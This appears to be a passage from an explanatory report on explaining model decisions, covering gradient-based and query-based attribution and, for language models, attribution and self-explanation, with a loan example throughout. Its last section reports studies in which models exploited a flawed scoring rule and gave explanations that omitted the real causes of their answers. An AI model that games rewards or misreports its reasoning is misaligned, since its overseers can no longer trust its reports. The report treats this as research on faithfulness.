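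Counterfactuals are harder to keep valid when the model is updated repeatedly. Kostrzewa and colleagues generated counterfactuals with RobX, then updated the classifier as 2,000 new records arrived from a simulated population whose correct decision boundary slowly rotated. Only 29 per cent of the counterfactuals still worked for a logistic regression, and 35 per cent for a tree-based model. On two other simulated populations, between 71 and 100 per cent still worked. Small, regular corrections to the counterfactuals kept at least 95 per cent valid in every case. But a correction changes the advice, which does not help someone who has already followed the old version for a year.

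Advice to applicants can itself lead to a model update. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines whether recommendations still work after applicants have acted on them and the lender has refitted its model to the results. If many people take a step that raises their score without making them more likely to repay, that step may no longer raise scores under the refitted model.

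Most of the robust methods in the table need weights, training records or retrained models, so the bank can use them much more easily than the applicant can. An outsider who can see scores can at least look for changes that clear the cutoff by a wide margin. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect applicants however the model changed.

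## Using gradients, estimated or supplied

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by following the target model's *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Gradients can also explain the decision already made, because the score is sensitive to features with steep slopes. The owner of a neural network can supply its gradient using *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the output through the layers and gives the slopes for all inputs in one pass. Otherwise, an explainer who sees scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model.

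Some outputs have no useful gradient. A hard label is constant except at the cutoff, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of the score from a model made of decision trees.

### From one slope to an average slope

If loans and missed payments could take any value, not just whole numbers, the slopes of the loan score would be 10 for income, −8 − 6 × missed payments for loans, and −6 × loans for missed payments. At the applicant's values, these are 10, −14 and −12. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the reference gives attributions of −20, −14 and −12. They sum to −46, which overshoots the 40-point gap just as leave-one-out did. Using the slopes at the reference applicant's values instead gives a sum of −34.

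Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*, which average the slopes along the straight line between the two inputs:

attribution(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the reference applicant, and α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x.

| | Income | Loans | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
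| Slope at the reference applicant | 10 | −8 | −6 |
| Slope halfway | 10 | −11 | −9 |
| Slope at the refused applicant | 10 | −14 | −12 |
| Average slope | 10 | −11 | −9 |
| Distance from the reference | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | −20 | −11 | −9 |

The attributions add up to −40, the full change in score from 42 to 2. This property is called *completeness*. Over a very short step along the line, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its share of the step, and these small changes add up to the total. Completeness holds for any model whose output has no jumps and has slopes almost everywhere. In practice, the explainer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the actual change, and they recommend checking the sum.

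The integrated gradients match the Shapley values because the lending formula is linear in each feature when the other two stay fixed. If the formula used the square of missed payments instead, all eight combinations of the two applicants' values would keep their scores, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The Shapley values would therefore still be −11 for loans and −9 for missed payments. Integrated gradients would be −10 for each, because they also depend on scores for values such as half a missed payment, which no applicant or training record can have.

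Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, in which the output is the smaller of two values. If both reference values are 0 and the input values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole change in output to the first value, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley values attribute half the change to each value. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

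### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest estimate uses *finite differences*. The explainer moves one input slightly up and slightly down and divides the difference between the outputs by the distance between the two inputs:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] ÷ 2h

With three loans the applicant would score −12, and with one loan 16, so the slope for loans is (−12 − 16) ÷ 2 = −14. The step size h matters more for a curved model, where a large step misses local detail. If the step is too small, rounding can hide the change in score. For example, €100 of extra income adds only 0.1 points, which usually wouldn't show in an interface that returns whole points.

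Making two queries per input is practical for three features but not for an image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Integrated gradients with 100 points would take about 30 million queries.

*Random-direction sampling* moves all the inputs at once. It multiplies the change in output by each input's movement, then averages over many random moves:

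estimate = (1/K) × Σ [f(x + σu) − f(x)] ÷ σ × u

Here u is a list of random numbers, one per input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. σ sets the size of the moves, and K is the number of moves. The effects of the other inputs tend to cancel in the average. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) uses a close variant for models that can only be queried.

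This takes K + 1 queries, however many inputs there are. *ZOIF* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's weights instead of its inputs, notes that the estimate is generally biased. On average, it gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the function. Smoothing can help because it gives slopes to models that have none. When a model returns only hard labels, for example, the estimate shows how the share of approvals among noisy copies of the input changes as the centre of the noise moves.

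But using fewer queries increases the error. With small steps and 100 random directions, the estimate of −14 for loans would typically be off by about 2.5 points. For a nearly linear model with n inputs and K random directions, the average squared error of the whole estimate is (n + 1)/K times the squared length of the true gradient. For the colour image and 5,000 directions, that factor is about 30, so the error would be much larger than the gradient itself. The method is practical for large images only if the explainer accepts less detail, for instance by changing neighbouring pixels together.

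An insider may also want to use *SmoothGrad*, which averages the true gradients at many noisy copies of an input to reduce visual noise in the explanation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, give the same explanation on average if they use the same Gaussian noise. Access to gradients therefore lets the explainer measure the same thing with much less computation.

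### Integrated gradients without the gradients

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, combine random sampling with integrated gradients. Their subtitle suggests that black-box explanations can become as good as white-box ones. The method, GEEX, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference image, such as a black image or a blurred copy of the original.
2. Pick a random point on the line from the reference to the original.
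3. Add random noise ε to the image at that point and submit it to the target model.
4. Multiply the model's score by ε/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and average over all queries.
5. Multiply the average for each pixel by the difference between the original and the reference.

GEEX spreads single noisy queries along the whole line instead of estimating a full gradient at each of a few points. It can then use neighbouring queries to help estimate the slope at each point. It also pairs each noise pattern with its opposite, which reduces random error.

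GEEX needs a numerical score. Its proofs assume that the score changes smoothly with the input, that the noise is centred on zero and independent between pixels, and that there are enough queries. For large images, Cai and Wunder blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. They acknowledge that this breaks the independence assumption and trades some correctness for usefulness.

They also state that the gradient estimate is unbiased, but this cannot be true for every smooth model. If a model cubes its only input, the slope at zero is 0, but the estimate approaches 3σ² as the number of queries grows. GEEX therefore explains a smoothed model, and its attributions add up to the difference between the smoothed model's outputs.

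In the experiments, each black-box method had 5,000 queries per image. To compare the explanations, Cai and Wunder removed pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measured the average proportional drop in the model's confidence. A larger drop is better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes, and ImageNet colour photographs.

| Images | Replacement for removed pixels | Integrated gradients | GEEX | RISE | LIME | Estimated gradient only | Random order |
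|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reference | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reference | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet | Reference | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet | Random noise | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

GEEX matched integrated gradients on the small images and beat the other black-box methods throughout, but it trailed integrated gradients on ImageNet. The larger number of pixels in ImageNet images probably explains most of this gap. The small images have 784 pixels, so 5,000 queries would be enough to compute three complete gradients by finite differences. The ImageNet classifier takes 268,203 values, so a single complete gradient would need more than 536,000 queries. GEEX's ImageNet score moved closer to that of integrated gradients as the number of queries increased.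 The claim of white-box quality therefore holds for small inputs, or when the explainer can make a very large number of queries.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the error and extend the method beyond images. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) add noise to one random rectangle of the image at a time. They prove that this gives less variable estimates if each pixel receives noise as often as it would when noise is added to the whole image. But if each rectangle covers a tenth of the image, meeting that condition takes ten times as many queries. They also applied their method to GPT-Vision, a closed model that answers in text. Since text has no slope, they propose measuring how much the answers differ in meaning.

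Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025), in *GEFA*, extend the approach to any type of input by estimating gradients in a substitute space. They prove that the resulting path method gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values. The loan example shows how gradients can lead to Shapley values even when the features are whole numbers. Suppose the explainer keeps each of the applicant's values with some probability p and otherwise uses the reference value. The average score is then

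42 − 20 p(income) − 8 p(loans) − 6 p(missed) − 6 p(loans) p(missed)

Unlike the loans, the probabilities can vary continuously. Averaging the slopes of this expression as all three probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives −20, −11 and −9. The result would be the same if the formula squared missed payments, because the explainer never submits a fractional number of them.

*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep estimated gradients close to changes that produce realistic images. It uses the same estimates for attributions and counterfactuals.

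### What partial access allows

An explainer can make small changes to the numbers in a word's embedding, but not to the word itself. If the owner returns gradients for the embeddings, the explainer can compute integrated gradients and add up the results for each token. If the owner accepts altered embeddings as inputs, the explainer can estimate the gradients. Receiving the embeddings alone is not enough, because they do not show how the output responds to changes.

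Sundararajan and colleagues used this approach on a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. The reference was a list of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real text. They defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

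Text generation is harder to explain, because each new token needs its own attribution and noise can accumulate. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Grad-ELLM needs gradients and intermediate values from the attention layers, so an outsider cannot run it on a model that returns only text or probabilities. Huang and Chan could test it on Llama and Mistral because those models' weights are public.

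For image classifiers, *Grad-CAM* needs access to only one inner layer, usually the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. If A_k is the k-th grid, then

w_k = average over the grid of ∂(class score) / ∂A_k

map = Σ w_k A_k, with negative values set to zero

Grids that raise the score get large weights, and the resulting map, enlarged to the size of the image, shows where those patterns occur. The explainer needs the layer's activations and the gradients of the score with respect to them, but not access to the earlier layers. The map is coarse because the grids are small. In ResNet50, each grid has 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

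An owner can also offer gradients through a remote interface without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks on closed models estimate gradients inefficiently when white-box access would provide them exactly. Estimating gradients is also inefficient for explanations, where one backward pass can replace 301,056 queries. The explainer can check a supplied gradient by querying the model at two points, slightly to either side of the input in a randomly chosen direction, and seeing whether the output changes as the gradient predicts.

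The risk to the owner depends on the model. Someone who guesses that the loan score combines income, loans, and loans × missed payments can recover all three coefficients from the single gradient 10, −14, −12. A gradient from a large network reveals much less, though many gradients together may reveal more. Casper and colleagues suggest that owners should be able to object to specific requests, with a process for settling disputes. In their view, designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open problem. Auditors could instead work at the owner's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

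### Flat regions, noise and the choice of reference

A feature can matter even when its gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input alone produced the output. This problem is called *saturation*. Integrated gradients avoid it here by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. Saturation is common when a classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1, and Cai and Wunder blame it for the low ImageNet score of the estimated gradient in the table above. True gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad also did worse than random order there, at 0.378 against 0.400, when the blurred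 reference replaced the removed pixels.

Gradients can also vary sharply between nearly identical inputs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measured the largest change in an explanation after small changes to the input. It was 1.448 for plain gradients, 1.203 for integrated gradients, and 0.735 for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies. The smoothed maps were also better at pointing to the labelled object. Neither result establishes that the maps are faithful to the model, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable, and a model may rely on the background instead of the object.

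Integrated gradients depend on the reference input as much as leave-one-out does. With zeros as the reference, the loan attributions become +30, −22 and −6. A pixel that matches the reference always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black reference, the black parts of an object get zero even if the classifier relies on them.

Using a straight path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also give complete attributions, but may treat two interchangeable features differently. For example, changing income first, then loans, then missed payments gives −20, −8 and −12, the first row of the Shapley table. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) reports that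 later papers contain counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. Still, formal conditions offer limited reassurance, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any method satisfying a standard set of them can produce attributions similar to the gradient times the input, which has well-known weaknesses.

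### Explanations of a randomised model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations of image classifiers depend on what the model has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that looks the same for both networks in a comparison cannot explain what the model learned.

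Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

After randomisation, the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients were unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still recognise the photographed bird in the map. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the slopes are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

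Later studies suggest that the tests are less decisive than they first appeared. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond when the model's weights are randomised, but found that results depend on how this is done. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared models trained to recognise different objects. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so its tests gave no reason to prefer either. Failing the original test is still a warning, but passing it proves little because even random noise generated from the model's weights would pass.

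The same concern applies to GEEX. On ImageNet its reference was a blurred copy of the photograph, and subtracting that copy from the original leaves mostly edges. Since GEEX multiplies its estimates by this difference, its maps would show fine outlines even if the estimates were pure noise. Cai and Wunder's deletion scores are therefore better evidence than the maps' visual similarity to those of integrated gradients. An outsider cannot randomise the target model's weights, but can run the same method on an untrained network and check whether the map looks much the same.

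## Explaining a language model behind an interface

Most of the methods described so far need a label or a number from the target model, but a language model behind a chat interface returns text. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with such a model, which reads the applicant's file and writes a paragraph recommending refusal. Anyone explaining the recommendation must first choose whether to measure the probability of the word "refuse", the probability of the whole paragraph, or how much the paragraph changes when part of the file is removed. These measures can give different explanations of the same answer.

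The wording also varies from run to run, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A different answer may be due to chance rather than the change to the file. Prompts are also long. A file of 15 sentences has 32,768 combinations of kept and removed sentences, and a real file may have hundreds of sentences. Most of the methods below treat sentences as the features, because deleting single words often leaves broken text unlike the model's usual input.

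### What the interfaces return

Some interfaces return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated and sometimes to the most likely alternatives. With these, an explainer can measure small changes in token probabilities without running the same prompt many times. Providers of the leading models now often withhold them.

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two provide no log-probabilities.

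Anthropic provides an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, always leaves that field empty, and returns exactly one answer per request. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects *temperature* settings below 1, which would make the choice of tokens less random.

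*Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper by researchers at Meta, left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its experiments because they expose no log-probabilities. For GPT-5, availability has varied by version. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* found no log-probabilities in the original models, but tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained some from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on several versions.

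Google at first moved in the other direction, adding log-probabilities for Gemini to its Vertex AI platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users have since reported losing them. One user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro for requests that had worked before. Another, J_Kvt, got no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

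| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Provider's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | Provider's documentation |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Provider's documentation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | User reports |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User report |

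Log-probabilities may be missing from a particular answer even when the model supports them. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* received an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the request also required the answer to follow a fixed format, which is how many businesses would ask for a decision. An explainer should therefore run a test request with the exact settings of the system being examined.

If the bank runs GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning on, switching reasoning off to obtain log-probabilities produces an explanation of a configuration that did not process the application.

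### Comparing the probability of one answer

Log-probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single word. Suppose the bank's model reads the file and answers the question "Should the bank refuse this application?" with yes or no. With the whole file, the probability of "yes" is 0.80. Without the sentence that records the missed payment, it falls to 0.55. In natural logarithms,

attribution = log(0.80 ÷ 0.20) − log(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19

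The sentence raised the odds of a refusal from about 1.2:1 to 4:1, a factor of 3.3. This method is leave-one-out with the log-odds as the output, and it needs one query for the full file and one for each sentence removed. Using log-odds also makes it possible to compare attributions between models.

*Surrogate Fidelity* applied this method to 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and removed 27,516 segments one at a time. The researchers chose tasks with fixed answers because an interface lists only the most likely tokens. When the answer must be yes or no, those tokens are nearly always spellings of the two words. In open-ended writing, the token an explainer is tracking may drop off the list after a sentence is removed, so the researchers expect many missing values.

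When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final word is much less informative. If the model has written "the missed payment is decisive, so the bank should refuse", the probability of "yes" as the next word may be close to 1, even if half of its other attempts would have reached the opposite answer. The relevant probability is an average over many runs of the reasoning, and the explainer can estimate it only by repeating the whole request.

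### Counting answers

With text-only access, the explainer submits each version of the file several times and counts the answers. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" with and without the sentence, and n is the number of samples of each version, the standard error of the measured drop is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The table applies this to the drop from 0.80 to 0.55.

| Samples of each version | Expected "yes" answers | Standard error | Typical 95% range for the drop |
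|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 and 11 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 80 and 55 | 0.06 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| 500 | 400 and 275 | 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

With 20 samples, the explainer could not be confident that the sentence had any effect, even though it more than triples the odds of refusal. With 100, the explainer could be confident that it had an effect but could not estimate the size precisely. If removing a weaker sentence lowered the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.75, the explainer would need about 560 samples of each version before the drop was twice its standard error.

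For a file of 15 sentences, sampling each of the 16 versions 100 times takes 1,600 answers, compared with 16 queries when the interface returns log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatible interface would require a separate request for each answer. Testing many sentences also produces false alarms, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level about one irrelevant sentence in twenty will appear to matter.

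Setting the temperature to zero would remove the variation but hide the effect, because the model would always choose the more likely word, which is "yes" at a probability of either 0.80 or 0.55. An interface that allows only normal sampling is therefore only a minor obstacle for this purpose.

Repeating the whole request also helps because the model writes new reasoning each time, so the count includes any influence the removed sentence had through that reasoning.

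### Attributing a whole paragraph

Counting identical answers does not work when the answers are paragraphs. If a paragraph has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the probability of producing it again is about 0.00003. An explainer therefore needs either a model that can compute the probability of a supplied text or a measure of similarity between texts.

*ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, takes the first approach. Its method resembles LIME, and its features are the sentences of the source material in the prompt. For each altered copy of the material, the explainer computes the probability that the model would write the original answer, or one chosen statement from it. The attributions come from a linear model with only a few features, fitted to the log-odds of these probabilities.

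ContextCite often needs only about 32 copies, even for material with many sentences, because a typical statement depends on few of those sentences. SPEX relies on a similar assumption, but ContextCite's linear model, like LIME's, has no terms for interactions.

ContextCite needs the probability of the old answer under a new prompt. An outsider can easily compute this for an open model but usually not for a closed one, because chat interfaces that return log-probabilities generally do so only for text the model has just generated.

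*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, which can work when the interface returns only text. It uses a *scalariser*, a function that turns an output text into a number. If the interface returns log-probabilities, the number can be the log-probability of the original answer. Otherwise, it is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to an altered prompt. MExGen can then apply leave-one-out or variants of LIME and Shapley sampling to that number.

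MExGen also reduces the number of queries needed for long prompts by first attributing the answer to paragraphs or sentences, then dividing only the most important of these into phrases or words. For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word separately takes 800 queries, while removing each sentence and then each word of the three most important sentences takes 100. This approach may miss a decisive word in a sentence that appeared unimportant as a whole, perhaps because another sentence repeats its content.

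The similarity measure can mislead when the text contains a decision. "The bank should approve this application" and "The bank should refuse this application" share almost all their words, so many similarity measures would rate them as close. A long refusal and a short one may get a lower similarity score. It seems safer to extract the verdict from each answer and count the verdicts, and to use similarity only for questions about the rest of the text.

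### Replacing a word with everything it might have been

Deleting a sentence changes the length and flow of a prompt, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing information. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by treating one token as unknown. Their score for a token is

log [ P(answer | prompt) ÷ P(answer | prompt with the token unknown) ]

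To compute the lower probability, they put every token in the model's vocabulary in the gap and average the results. The weight of a candidate v is proportional to

P(v | text before the gap) × P(text after the gap | text before the gap, v)

This is conditional replacement, with the target model supplying the distribution of replacement values. Suppose the file records that the applicant "missed" a payment, and the only other plausible word is "made". Suppose also that the weights are 0.4 for "missed" and 0.6 for "made", and that the probability of the refusal is 0.80 with "missed" and 0.30 with "made". The weighted average probability is then 0.50, and the score for "missed" is log(0.80 ÷ 0.50), or 0.47.

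But if the next sentence mentions a late-payment fee, the weight of "missed" rises almost to 1 and its score falls almost to zero. The missed payment may still be the reason for the refusal, but the model could have inferred it from the fee. Conditional leave-one-out had the same problem with two inputs that always agree. A score near zero therefore shows that the word added little to the rest of the prompt, but the fact it conveys may still have mattered.

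A negative score means other words would have made the answer more likely. In one test, a prompt labelled "Passage" described the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer containing the right year, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. The model's top replacement for that part was the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly. This is only one case, but it shows how an attribution can suggest a useful experiment.

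They tested the score on eight open models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and seven prompts. On six of the models, they compared it with LIME, occlusion and three other methods, and report that it usually did better or about as well. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. The calculation also takes a lot of compute. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt requires about two million altered prompts. To reduce this number, they suggest using only the most likely replacements in future.

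Unlike LIME, where the explainer must choose a kernel width, the score has no settings to choose. But calculating it requires the probabilities the model assigns to supplied text and to its whole vocabulary, so an outsider with only a chat interface could not do it, though the model's owner could.

### Influence that passes through earlier text

A language model generates each token from the prompt and its own earlier output, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the final recommendation indirectly, by changing the text that comes before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) argues that many existing methods miss this because they add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token.

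Suppose the model first writes "This applicant is unreliable" and then "The bank should refuse". The table shows how much each sentence depended directly on the text before it, as shares that add up to 1.

| Generated sentence | Income in the file | Missed payment in the file | "This applicant is unreliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This applicant is unreliable" | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| "The bank should refuse" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

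If the explainer measures only direct influence on the recommendation, income appears to be the only reason in the file. The CAGE method also divides the intermediate sentence's share of 0.8 between the facts in the file that influenced that sentence. Income then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the missed payment gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On four versions of Llama and Qwen, CAGE improved the fidelity of existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average. It discards negative influences to keep the shares positive. In the bank's file, a sentence that favoured approval would disappear from the explanation, although an applicant might want to know that it had influenced the model. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice because negative values can cancel out or grow unstable as they pass through the graph.

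The method also requires access to the intermediate text. Anthropic's compatible interface returns none of Claude's reasoning, and its native interface can return a summary of it. A graph built from a summary would connect sentences that the model did not process while answering.

### A surrogate that learns from text alone

Someone who has text-only access to a model and many answers to explain can instead train a separate network on the model's past answers. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) call their version ESCI in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*.

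1. Collect 20,000 prompts with the target model's answers, and split both into sentences.
2. Train a first network to compute an *energy* for any prompt and answer, which should be low when they belong together. The contrasting examples include answers written by people or another model, and parts of prompts paired with parts of unrelated answers.
3. Train a second network to select prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen answer sentence. The remaining prompt sentences should have high energy with it, and a penalty discourages long selections.
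4. Apply the second network to a new prompt and answer.

The fourth step needs no queries to the target model, whereas the sentence-level version of LIME in the same experiments used 1,000 queries for each prompt of about 15 sentences. ESCI therefore needs fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. However, the trained networks are specific to one kind of task, and a new version of the target model would probably require new training data.

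To measure fidelity, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write short biographies from lists of isolated facts. For a chosen sentence in a biography, each method selected the facts that had most influenced it. The target model then wrote the biography again, once from the selected facts and once from the others. A separate model scored how far each new text implied the original sentence. The *faithfulness gap* is the first text's score minus the second's, so a larger gap is better.

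| Method | Gap on Llama | Gap on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words in the facts and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The target model's own selection | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Black-box LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |

A grey-box version of LIME, which used log-probabilities, reached 0.149 on Llama, only slightly better than black-box LIME. ESCI came fairly close to methods that query the target model for every explanation, but did not beat either version of LIME on Llama.

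One reason may be what Rezaee and colleagues call vulnerability to paraphrasing. Grey-box LIME measures the probability of the original sentence's exact wording. If removing a fact from the prompt leads the model to write "he made his debut in 1993" instead of "his first season was 1993", that probability drops and the removed fact appears important, even though the content has not changed. Black-box LIME generates a new text for every altered prompt and compares it with the original sentence using BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context and so tolerates rewording. Log-probabilities are more precise, but they measure the exact wording, which may not be what someone seeking an explanation wants to know about.

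How the methods rank depends on how similarity is measured. With sentence embeddings, black-box LIME had gaps of about 0.30 on both models, while ESCI's were only 0.023. Rezaee and colleagues attribute LIME's lead to shared wording and prefer the implication test. A weakness of that test is that it discards the verdict "neutral" and forces a choice between implication and contradiction. Scores also depend on how many facts a method selects. Random selection probably scored far below zero because it chose few facts and left most of the information in the other group.

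They also applied ESCI to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, but compared ESCI's selections with those of other language models instead of measuring fidelity. ESCI's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's leading choices 75 per cent of the time. This agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity, since Gemini has no access to GPT-4o mini's internal workings.

ESCI can misattribute a decision because it learns which prompt sentences and answer sentences tend to go together. If the bank's model refused people because of their postcode but always wrote about their income, ESCI could link the refusal to the income sentence. Removing each prompt sentence in turn and asking the model again would be more likely to reveal the effect of the postcode.

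### The reasons a model gives for itself

An explainer can also ask the model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This takes one query, needs no log-probabilities, and gives a result that is easy to read. In the biography experiment, asking the target model to rate the facts behind its own sentence gave the largest gap in the table for Gemma, but for Llama it did little better than matching words. Rezaee and colleagues describe ESCI as better than self-explanation, but on this measure that was true only for Llama.

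In the best-known tests, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias, while the others gave reasons connected with the question.

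Reasoning models do better on such tests, but they still omit many causes of their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

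They also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a different set of cues. R1 described a cue's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where the cue affected its answer, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning. R1's rates of 39 and 59 per cent depend on the cues and on what counts as a mention, so neither applies directly to a loan decision.

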